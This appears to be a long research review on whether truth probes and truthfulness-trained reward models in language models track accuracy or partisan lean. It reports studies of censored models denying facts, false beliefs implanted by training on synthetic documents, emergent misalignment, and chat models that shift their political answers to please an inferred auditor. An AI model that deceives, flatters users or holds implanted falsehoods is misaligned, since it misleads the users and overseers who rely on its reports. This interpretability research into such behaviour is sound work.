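Part of the effect on the truth probes may have a simpler explanation. The probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is computing how its reply will begin. A conservative persona about to reject a liberal claim could produce a "false" reading there, even if earlier positions still represent the claim as true. When the researchers averaged activations over the whole user message instead, the directions differed between personas in nearly the same pattern, but by about half as much. This suggests that using the final token exaggerates the effect without creating it, although the researchers ran this check on the geometry of the directions, not on the truth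 probes.

### Accuracy or slant in the default reading

The system prompt does not change whether a claim is true, so the drop from 98% to below 50% cannot reflect accuracy. This conclusion does not require truth labels. The median of 86% for liberal claims with no persona is harder to interpret. It could mean that the probe favours liberals, that the liberal claims are mostly true, or both.

The choice of topics makes this ambiguity severe. The liberal claim on climate change will usually match what nearly all climate scientists believe, and the liberal claim on the 2020 election matches what courts and election officials found. For claims like these, truth, expert consensus and liberal endorsement coincide almost as closely as they do for plain facts such as the location of Paris, so the test set has the same weakness as the training set. Using medians adds to the problem, because a perfect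 truth probe would give the liberal claims a high median even if just over half of them were true.

Pairs of opposing claims control for subject matter, but perhaps not for strength of wording. For example, "Massive voter fraud occurred" is a bold claim, while its natural opposite, that fraud was rare, is cautious. If the conservative claim in a pair tends to be bolder, a probe could score it lower for that reason alone.

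Some of the findings favour accuracy as the explanation. Many conservative claims scored as false even under the conservative persona, so something was holding their scores down that the instruction could not remove. That might be the evidence in the training text, although a model could also have learned that plenty of American conservatives accept climate change. The near-zero cosine between "liberal" and "good" also counts against a general preference for whatever is liberal. If the default model had one, it should show up there, at least faintly. (The helpful-assistant prompt did produce a faint association.)

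The morality results point the other way. Evidence cannot settle whether abortion is acceptable, so accuracy cannot explain why the probes rated nearly all the liberal actions acceptable by default. Calling this a slant would require a comparison with conservative actions, since a probe might rate most disputed actions from either side acceptable. Llama's answers suggest a difference, because it tended to endorse the liberal actions and challenge the conservative ones. But the rating counted practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge, so a model that declined, for safety reasons, to help someone get a gun would look liberal.

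*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives a further reason for caution about Llama's apparent lean. In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the same chat model that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Llama completed the political ones with balanced summaries, and nearly all 84 prompts fell slightly on the Republican side of the direction. Tam cannot explain this offset, but argues that the left lean in other studies may come from test formats that force a model to agree or disagree.

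A truth probe forces this kind of choice because it places every claim somewhere between false and true. But Kozlowski and colleagues also let Llama answer freely, with "ambivalent" as a possible rating, and it still leaned liberal. The forced-choice format is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a question that begins "Is it true that" is more likely to produce a verdict than an unfinished sentence is. Tam's direction measures whose text a passage resembles, not which claims the model treats as true.

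Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that putting a probe's raw score through σ forces it into the range from 0 to 1 without making it a calibrated probability. A probe is calibrated if about 86% of the claims that it scores at 0.86 are true. Checking this on the 360 disputed claims requires truth labels, and calibration on Wikipedia facts would not guarantee calibration on disputed claims. A median of 86% therefore shows which side of the boundary the claims fall on, but it does not mean that the model is 86% sure of them.

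### Claims that could tell the two apart

Only some claims can distinguish an accurate probe from one that favours liberals, and the table lists six of them. Its entries for the camps are expectations that a survey would have to confirm.

| Claim | Camp more likely to accept it | Accurate? | Score from an accurate probe | Score from a liberal-leaning probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election | conservatives | no | low | low |
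| One eruption of Mount Etna emits more carbon dioxide than humanity does | conservatives | no | low | low |
| Human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950 | liberals | yes | high | high |
| The US spends almost three times as much per person on health care as the UK | liberals | partly | low or middling | high |
| Under the health care law, everybody will have lower rates | liberals | no | low | high |
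| Most American gun deaths are suicides | conservatives | yes | high | low |

The first three claims are useless for this purpose, and collecting more like them would not help. The Mount Etna claim comes from *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), a study of how well language models simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation. Other items in the study show how hard it is to write suitable claims. One is that growing polar bear numbers prove global warming is exaggerated or a hoax. It combines a statistic with a conclusion, so a low score could reflect either part. Another is that the Paris climate treaty is useless, which is partly a value judgement. A third is that the government restricted COVID-19 tests before an election. This would presumably appeal to whichever camp is out of power, so its political side depends on the country and the year.

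The health spending claim is from Bernie Sanders, who also said that the US spends 50% more than France. PolitiFact rated his statement Half True in December 2022, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on using crowds to judge misinformation. Exaggerations like this are useful because the liberal position is right about the direction but the number is too high. A probe that tracks agreement with the liberal position should score the claim about as high as a correct version with a smaller number, while a probe that tracks factual accuracy should score it lower. The comparison works only if the model has learned the real figures.

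The last two rows separate the explanations most clearly. A high score for the claim about health insurance rates and a low one for the claim about suicides would be evidence of slant. The test needs many such pairs, because the model may hold a mistaken belief about either subject.

*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), another study of crowdsourced fact-checking, uses 120 PolitiFact statements, ten by Democrats and ten by Republicans at each of the six truth ratings, so party and accuracy are unrelated in this sample. Like LIAR, though, it records who made each statement but not who believes it.

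The sample is also small. Leaving out the two middle ratings, Half True and the one below it, leaves 40 statements from each party, half of them accurate. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 among statements with the same party and accuracy. The standard error of the difference between the parties is then

0.3 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.07,

so only a partisan gap of about 13 percentage points or more would stand out from chance. For comparison, the liberal persona raised the sparse-autoencoder probe's median by 7 points. It would be cheaper to have people who don't know the scores label the existing 360 claims as true, false or unsettled. If even 30 of the 180 liberal claims turned out to be false, their default scores would be more informative than the other 150.

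### Other fact-trained probes on political and disputed topics

No independent replication of the persona experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Three related studies apply probes trained on neutral data to claims where accuracy and some other factor diverge.

Developers train the Chinese Qwen3 models to avoid or deny certain facts about the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, so the approved answer on these topics can be false. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they contain the information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used linear probes trained on data unrelated to Chinese politics to detect false answers on these topics. With one of the two models, the probes did nearly as well as asking the model to check the answer. With the other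 they did worse, but still detected some of the falsehoods. A probe that measured only whether post-training favored an answer should have scored the censored answers as true.

Unlike the others, those probes learned from 306 pairs in which the model's reply stayed the same and only the user's instruction changed, from giving accurate information to giving false information. One such reply named the blue whale as the largest mammal. A probe trained this way may detect that the model is supposed to mislead rather than that a statement is false. Casademunt and colleagues also chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on ten censored questions. The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them. Western accounts of these topics are very probably right, but a probe that tracked agreement with them would have scored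 as well as one that tracked accuracy.

*Social Priors* offers causal evidence that a claim's truth score can depend on the documents a model was trained on. Researchers further trained copies of Qwen3-32B, each on one of four sets of about 12,000 invented documents. The sets described the same tasks but gave different reasons why people use AI assistants: to help others, to exploit them, to get ahead legitimately, or just to finish a task. A truth direction fitted before this training scored the account in each copy's documents as more true than the rival accounts, and the result held when they negated the claims.

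This shows that a probe's truth reading can follow what the training text asserts, but not that the reading is unaffected by evidence. The invented documents included research papers and presented their claim as an established finding, so a reader with no other source would reasonably believe it. The voter fraud claim is different because ordinary training data contains assertions of fraud as well as court rulings and audits that contradict them. A closer test would take a model already trained on the rulings, train it further on thousands of documents asserting the fraud, and measure how many it takes to change the probe's reading.

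Researchers can use past errors to vary who believes a claim while holding its truth fixed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, collected falsehoods that historical figures would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, and falsehoods on similar topics that they would have rejected. They scored both sets with probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements, using a scale on which plain false statements average 0 and plain true ones average 1. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the figures, the falsehoods the figures would have believed averaged 0.43. The training added only 0.05, so the average must have been about 0.38 without a persona.

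A discredited belief that many people once held can thus score well above an ordinary falsehood. The probe may be responding to how often old texts assert such beliefs, or to how plausible they sound. Some of the effect may come from wording, since statements about science resemble the training sentences less than statements about cities do. But true statements already accepted in the same eras averaged 0.86, so wording probably doesn't explain most of the difference. If modern political falsehoods behave similarly, a middling score would indicate that many people accept the claim, not that evidence supports it.

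Persona prompts moved the scores much less in Sturgeon and colleagues' study than in Kozlowski's. Falsehoods that the persona would have believed did not move into the region of true statements. The difference may be partly because Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the statement, before the tokens that introduce the reply. Their model was also larger, and playing Charles Darwin may be more clearly role-play for a language model than answering as a Republican.

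## Political lean in reward models trained only on truthfulness

Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes without changing the language models. Training a reward model also changes the underlying language model. Developers use reward models in post-training to score a chat model's answers, usually by how much people would like them. But researchers can also train a reward model to score true statements above false ones, which makes it work much like a truth probe.

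A reward model is a language model with a single numerical output in place of its next-token predictions. It normally takes the activation h at the last token of the final layer and computes a weighted sum, r = w · h, as a linear probe does. It learns from pairs of texts. In the standard formula, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out, the probability that the first text is the better one is

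e^(r₁) / [e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂).

Truthfulness training uses pairs of texts, the first true and the second false, and reduces the penalty −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two texts. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give the true text a probability, σ(r₁ − r₂), of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.20. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither, and no particular score marks the boundary between true and false.

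If the network stays fixed, the difference in reward between two statements, r₁ − r₂, equals w · (h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are their activations and w is the learned weight vector. Training is then logistic regression on the difference between the activations, which produces a linear probe. Ordinary reward-model training also adjusts the network that produces h, so it can strengthen faint features or shift the activations of political statements relative to each other. If both statements in every training pair are politically neutral, the penalty barely constrains how the model scores left-wing or right-wing statements, so any political lean is a side effect of learning to separate the neutral ones.

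### Left-leaning scores in 11 of 12 cases

Post-training data usually aims at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, which makes it hard to say which aim causes chat models to lean left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated truthfulness, apparently for the first time. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | True example | False example |
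|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | You will see your reflection | You will summon Bloody Mary |
| FEVER | Wikipedia facts about people and things | Usain Bolt is a person who sprints | Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports |
| SciQ | Science questions | Ozone in the atmosphere shields us from ultraviolet light | Ozone in the atmosphere shields us from pollution |
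| Generated facts | 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | The first human walked on the moon in the 1950s |

The reward models started from Pythia models that had no post-training, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on each dataset in five separate runs, with one pass through a different training portion each time. Training updated every weight in the smallest model but only a small set of added weights in the other two. If each generated statement appears in one pair, the dataset of generated statements supplies about 1,600 training pairs, enough for only about 13 updates in batches of 128.

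To test for political lean, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" and the right-leaning one is "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers".

Averaged over the five runs, left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. If each combination were an independent coin toss, 11 or more would lean left only 0.3% of the time. But all 12 used the same test statements and started from models pretrained on the same text, so a single quirk in the statements or the pretraining text could have produced the whole pattern.

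The gap usually grew with model size. But it is measured in raw average scores, so part of the growth could come from larger models' scores being more spread out.

Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also favoured the left-leaning statements, and the larger ones did so more strongly. They differ in training data as well as size, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

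### The lean by topic

Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the gap in scores between right- and left-leaning statements varies by topic. For the truthfulness-trained models, the gap for each topic is the sum of a general coefficient for right-leaning statements, −0.050, and a coefficient specific to that topic. For labour unions, for example, the gap is −0.050 − 0.182 = −0.232. A negative gap means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

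| Topic | Topic coefficient, truthfulness training | Total gap, truthfulness training | Total gap, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Healthcare | +0.067 | +0.017 | −0.544 |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 | +0.125 |
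| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 | −0.483 |

The two kinds of reward model use different scales, so only the signs and the order of topics can be compared between the last two columns. The especially strong left lean on climate reported in the paper's summary appears only in the models trained on human preferences. For the truthfulness-trained models, the climate coefficient is indistinguishable from zero.

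Right-leaning statements scored higher than left-leaning ones on five of the 15 topics in the regression. The topic coefficients for the two kinds of model have a correlation of about 0.16 across all 15 topics. Some of the estimates are noisy, but these results are not what one would expect if both kinds of training simply brought out the same preference for claims that liberals accept.

### The two explanations they checked

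Overt political content in the training data is unlikely to explain the reward models' lean. Fulay and colleagues searched the four datasets for political keywords and read the matches. They found some political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training the models. Few of the removed items had any lean. One that did was a SciQ question about the main cause of recent global warming, with "human actions" as the answer. They also used GPT-3.5 to check 1,000 examples from each dataset and found little political content.

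The lean could also come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words such as "not", a model that learns to give statements with "not" lower scores will lean left regardless of their political content. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier using only counts of words and of two- and three-word sequences. On the generated facts, it leaned left much as the reward models did, so style may well explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to theirs.

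This check is weaker than the one for political content because a reward model can learn stylistic features that no list of short phrases captures. Many false statements in the FEVER samples deny or restrict something, with phrases such as "refused to direct anything" and "has only ever been an author". Many right-leaning statements in the TwinViews samples also oppose or limit something, with words such as "undermine", "distort" and "minimized". A language model could treat all of these as negative in tone, but the classifier can't connect a word in TwinViews with a different word in FEVER.

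### What the checks left open

Training of almost any kind may shift a model's political scores. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained four chat models on political and neutral datasets, then gave them a 62-question test of political orientation. Scores shifted significantly about as often after neutral training as after political training. Every dataset shifted Mistral's scores. Random shifts would not favour the left 11 times out of 12, but the result shows the need for a comparison with training unrelated to truth. Fulay and colleagues left that comparison for future work.

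An easy comparison would be to swap the labels and train the same models to prefer false statements. If left-leaning statements still scored higher, the lean would come from the training process or the test statements. If the lean reversed, it would depend on some difference between the true and false training statements, although that difference could be style. Training only w, with the network fixed, would show how much of the lean a probe could find in the pretrained activations.

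Pretraining is a plausible source of the lean. Fulay and colleagues suggest that a model may learn at this stage how politicised some issues are. It may also learn to associate left-leaning positions with reliable or educated writing. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News in December 2024 that language models learn entangled representations, so training for one task can bring out unintended biases.

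Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide direct evidence of such inheritance, though not of a left or right lean. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, Llama-based reward models tend to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based ones favour words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, far more than the generated facts could supply, so Fulay's training probably left much of what Pythia had learned in place. Repeating the truthfulness experiment with base models from several developers would show whether the lean varies with pretraining.

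The test statements could be lopsided too. Yoo and Shin (2025) found in *Fair or Framed?* that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote them, chose the left-leaning statement 92% of the time when it had to pick one from a pair based on TwinViews. A model with this preference may write more persuasive statements for the left. Fulay and colleagues say they told the model to keep the two sides similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. They did use Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to check that the statements suited their sides. It gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative.

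In one printed pair, the left-leaning statement is "Public transportation should be accessible and affordable to reduce traffic congestion and air pollution", and the right-leaning one is that investment in public transport "should be minimized, and individuals should rely on private vehicles". Few conservatives would object to the first statement, but many would reject the second. A model that scored statements by how many people accept them would therefore score the first higher, regardless of its own political lean.

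### Could the lean be accuracy?

Most of the pairs printed in the paper are normative, like the one about paid family leave, so neither statement is more accurate. If a model consistently scores one side higher on such pairs, something other than accuracy is responsible.

Other statements make factual claims. One left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and its right-leaning counterpart is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The prediction about jobs is factual and the claim about the market is largely factual, but "waste" adds a value judgement. If the evidence supported the left's factual claims more often than the right's, an accurate model would lean left on them. Labelling the factual statements true or false would show how much of the gap this explains, but TwinViews has no such labels.

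Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, defends the accuracy explanation. The argument is that honest models will contradict the right more often because they follow the best evidence or expert consensus, and people on the far right are more likely to reject that consensus on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' result as support and suggests that scientific consensus on climate and public health probably explains it.

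The general argument is reasonable for factual claims, but it fits this experiment poorly. The truthfulness-trained models leaned left about three and a half times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, and they leaned slightly right on healthcare. If scientific consensus were the main cause, the lean on climate change should be among the strongest. Hagendorff also attributes political lean to post-training rather than pretraining. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models already make mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the lean is generally milder than in chat models.

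### Larger and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the truthfulness training on a newer family of base models. Later studies test parts of the result, mostly with chat models.

Later studies broadly support the trend with size. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found the strongest agreement with left-leaning parties in the larger models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar shift towards the libertarian left in newer chat models across 14 languages. Larger models know more facts, which fits the accuracy explanation, but they may also have learned political associations better. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests another explanation, that the smallest models often score near the centre because they barely respond to the content of the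 statements. This could also apply to the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

The lean depends on the model and the test. On Yoo and Shin's rewritten version of TwinViews, GPT-4o picked the left-leaning statement 98% of the time, while Mistral Small picked it 49% of the time. When the same researchers asked GPT-4o to write news articles from sets of opinions, 47% of the articles leaned right. Elle scored seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys, including two of the three preference-trained models that Fulay and colleagues tested. The models' answers best matched those of less educated people from the South, which is hard to reconcile with a simple left lean. However, Elle's measure compares whole distributions of answers, so a reward model that scores all the options about equally may match whichever group is most divided.

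AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, come closest to showing how training could create a lean in truth judgements. They gave models PolitiFact claims with invented profiles of the posters, varying the poster's job. Before post-training, OLMo-2 32B was slightly more inclined to call a claim true if the poster had a lower-status job, but afterwards it was slightly more inclined to call such a claim false. The model represented the job equally clearly before and after post-training. Before post-training, the direction for lower status pointed partly away from the direction for "false" (cosine −0.24), but this opposition disappeared in the first stage of post-training.

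The effect was under one percentage point, and it depended on the recipe. Two models trained with the same open recipe developed the suspicion, while Meta's own post-training of one of the same base models did not produce it. To rule out random drift, AlDahoul and Zaki also measured how much training changed the effect of irrelevant details, such as the poster's star sign, and counted a change Δ only if

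Δ − 1.96 √(SE² + σ²) > 0,

where SE is the standard error of Δ and σ is the typical drift for irrelevant details. Fulay's experiment could use the same safeguard, with pairs of statements that differ in some non-political respect. Researchers could also measure whether truthfulness training turns the direction for left-leaning text towards the truth direction.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that the six newer chat models it covers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all lean left on three different sets of questions. When the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, the answers moved right, and the models that leaned furthest left by default tended to move the most (a correlation of 0.80, though from only six models). As with the persona prompts, this shift cannot reflect accuracy.

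## Whether the score follows the model's own view or an adopted viewpoint

When Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, a fixed truth probe gave the same political claims different scores. The model may have a stable representation of whether each claim is true, in which case a good probe would give the same score under either persona. Or it may represent a claim as true only relative to a context, such as the preceding text or the character it is playing, and the probe may be measuring that correctly. Experiments on less political subjects can help distinguish these explanations, because researchers can change the context or the training text while the truth of a claim stays the same.

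### Premises and instructions

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how a probe's score for a sentence depends on the sentences before it. In one of their datasets, the model reads a school science question, some premises and a proposed answer. For example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, one premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the proposed answer is June. The text calls each premise either correct or incorrect, and the probe scores the claim that the answer is correct.

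Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B without any premises. Its average score for right answers was 0.78 when the text called the premises correct and 0.59 when it called them incorrect. For wrong answers, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. They found no layer where a probe both did better than guessing and was unaffected by the premises.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. The probe may be estimating the probability of the claim given the premise, P(H | Q), rather than the probability of the claim alone, P(H). But much of the movement had nothing to do with evidence. Random characters in place of the premises typically moved this probe's score about as much as the real premises did (a ratio of 1.04), and unrelated premises moved it nearly as much (0.90). Training with premises present roughly halved the first ratio and lowered the second to 0.58.

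A model can accept a premise as stated or rely on its own assessment of it. Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the later layers, the tuned version responded more strongly to whether the text called a premise correct. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more likely to represent as true what it has just read, even against its own assessment. Schouten and colleagues also pushed the activations of affirmed premises in Llama 2 13B towards "false", and the scores of the answers those premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. A partisan assertion early in a prompt could similarly raise the scores of related claims.

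An instruction can change a probe's score without supplying any evidence or viewpoint. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements about cities, and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" The two directions were almost at right angles. The angle alone is weak evidence, because with only 1,116 training statements in 4,096 dimensions, many different directions can separate true from false. But probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other, and the bare-statement probes lost a lot of accuracy at some layers when the question was added. The question gives no information about the cities, so it is hard to describe these differences as a change of belief.

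The direction also depends on how much work it takes to judge a statement. Llama separated true from false statements about cities in its early layers, but did so for arithmetic only in much later ones. A probe trained on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Many political claims also take several steps to judge. To check a claim about the ratio of US to UK health care spending per person, a model needs two figures and a division. A middling score on such a claim may mean that the model has not worked out the answer by the token where the probe is applied.

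### Conversations that reverse the score

Longer contexts can turn a truth score upside down, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then added "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer and trained a logistic regression on the activation at that word. For each question, the margin is

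φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻),

where φ is the probe's score in log-odds, a⁺ is the factually right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the margin is 3. A negative margin means that the wrong answer looks truer to the probe.

The researchers began with a prompt that announced it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. With this prompt, the margins for ordinary science questions became negative. The probe had perhaps learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So the researchers trained a stricter probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelled by the facts. Because the expected answer no longer predicted the label, the probe had to rely on something else.

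The stricter probe still reversed during two conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers inserted both into its context as if it had. The table gives the model's accuracy on each set of questions.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
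|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The probe's margins followed the same pattern, staying positive for general facts and becoming negative for the subject of each conversation. The probe would have caught very few false answers about chakras, because it now scored them as true.

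The reversals were easy to undo. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing rather than a change in the model's knowledge. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects, so a claim's presence in the context is not enough to explain the reversals. The scores shifted somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the largest one, and hardly at all in the 4-billion version.

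The experiment covers few conversations, and nobody can be sure of the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness, though the chakra questions are less ambiguous. If political claims behave similarly, a party's claims may get higher truth scores after a model has argued for that party for several turns than after it has read an article quoting them. This is a guess based on the contrast between conversations and stories.

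### Historical beliefs and the endorsement direction

The role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues found far more stability. It covers ten personas based on historical figures, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic ones, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 that they would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a difference in scores between the two sets can't reflect accuracy.

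The researchers trained a second probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, which is as close to a right angle as one could ask for. This matters because of what a right angle does to a score. Let w be the weights of the truth probe and n the endorsement direction. Moving an activation h by an amount c along n changes the score from w · h to

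w · (h + c·n) = w · h + c(w · n),

and the last term vanishes when w and n are at right angles. A model can then represent that Darwin would have accepted a claim without making the claim look any truer to the probe.

The result could have been different, because training statements about cities are no better at separating truth from Victorian beliefs than from a modern camp's beliefs. An equal blend of the endorsement direction and a direction perpendicular to it would have had a cosine of about 0.71 with the endorsement direction.

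Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, though, so the scores are better evidence. On the truth probe's raw scale, true statements that people of the era accepted averaged 0.41, believed falsehoods −1.10 and rejected falsehoods −0.97. Past belief did not raise the score, so it probably doesn't explain why historical misconceptions score higher than plain falsehoods about cities. Without a persona, the rejected falsehoods score about as high as the misconceptions, which suggests that the difference comes from the subject matter or the subtlety of the errors.

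This result may not carry over to politics, for two reasons. First, the endorsement probe may have learned to recognise a kind of falsehood, because the instructions asked for superseded theories in the believed set, but for fabricated events and errors already debunked at the time in the rejected set. Second, almost nobody now argues for the luminiferous aether, and modern text that mentions it usually explains that it does not exist, whereas false political claims have living defenders who write as though they were true. A near-zero cosine between truth and the endorsement of a present-day party would be much stronger evidence that a truth probe does not track partisanship.

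Personas had some effect on the probe's scores. When a system prompt assigned Llama 3.3 70B a persona, scores fell for every kind of statement, but by 0.91 for falsehoods the persona would believe and 1.88 for falsehoods it would reject. The believed falsehoods still did not move into the region of true statements. Part of the gap between the two kinds of falsehood has little to do with the particular person. The gap was 0.88 when the prompt contained 32 question-and-answer pairs from the right person's biography, 0.67 with pairs from other people's biographies, and 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts.

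The model's behaviour was consistent with the small shift in its scores. The researchers had it assert a claim in character and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on 300 answers in the persona's voice, Llama defended 14% of the falsehoods that people of the era believed, compared with 65% of the true statements they accepted. It often backed down while staying in character.

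Deeper training had larger effects. One method trains the model on a written account of a character's worldview and on reflections in the character's voice. Llama then defended 62% of the falsehoods the character believes, and their truth scores rose by 0.12, compared with 0.05 after the lighter training, on a scale from 0 (plain falsehood) to 1 (plain truth). It also denied modern facts more often. The largest rise, 0.28, was for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them. It came from training on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave well beyond medicine (called emergent misalignment).

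Political personas moved truth scores much more than these historical personas did, perhaps partly because of the claims involved. A model has learned from a lot of present-day text whose writers sincerely assert each party's position, but from hardly any whose writers sincerely assert that the aether exists.

### Beliefs added by training

Training can change a probe's scores more than any of these prompts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. To implant a claim, they generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with it, then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then fitted a standard truth probe on general knowledge and counted an implantation as successful only if the probe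 classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. The probe usually did both, except with the most blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

A persuasive system prompt produced the same reversal without any training. But when the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should reason from common sense, the trained model mostly kept its claim, while the prompted model's support for its claim dropped sharply. The two also held up differently in a debate with another model. So the same probe reading can accompany a claim the model drops when challenged or one it defends through several rounds of argument.

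A more demanding probe could tell most implanted falsehoods from real facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects that they had left alone, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects before testing it on the remaining one. The probes failed on the most plausible falsehoods, which included every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and the probes may have picked up on traces of that.

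In *Social Priors*, four copies of a model each read a different account of why people use AI assistants. In each copy, a truth direction fixed beforehand gave the highest score to the account that copy had read. At most one of the accounts can be true, so the highest-scoring account was false in at least three copies.

The copies also acted on what they had learned. The researchers gave each one $10 and let it send any part to a partner who could return some of the money. When the record showed that the partner had kept nearly everything in ten exchanges, the copy trained on stories of exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The models' stated beliefs shifted even when only 1% of the training text described exploitative users, and they still differed between copies after a system message warned that the training had included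 false information.

A model trained on one camp's news could plausibly likewise come to represent that camp's claims as true. False political claims often describe conceivable events, closer to a golfer's reported career decision (one of Slocum's plausible cases) than to a new law of gravity. An accurate probe of such a model would classify the camp's claims as true, and improving the probe would not help because the error would be in the model.

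But the analogy is weaker for ordinary pretraining, where documents contradict each other. Partisan writing is also often recognizably partisan, and a model can predict it well by representing who is speaking, without representing the claim as true. The 1% result may also mislead, since the other 99% of the text presumably contained little that contradicted an account of why people use AI assistants. Slocum and colleagues also caution that they implanted isolated facts, not connected belief systems or values, and political outlooks consist of both.

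### One belief or several

Part of the context dependence is a fault in the method. Random characters, which are not evidence, and a question about correctness, which doesn't express a viewpoint, both changed what probes measured. The faults may also be specific to a subject. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a "truthfulness spectrum" hypothesis that models have truth directions ranging from general ones to ones that work only in a single domain. A probe fitted on claims about cities could therefore follow a direction that works poorly on election claims.

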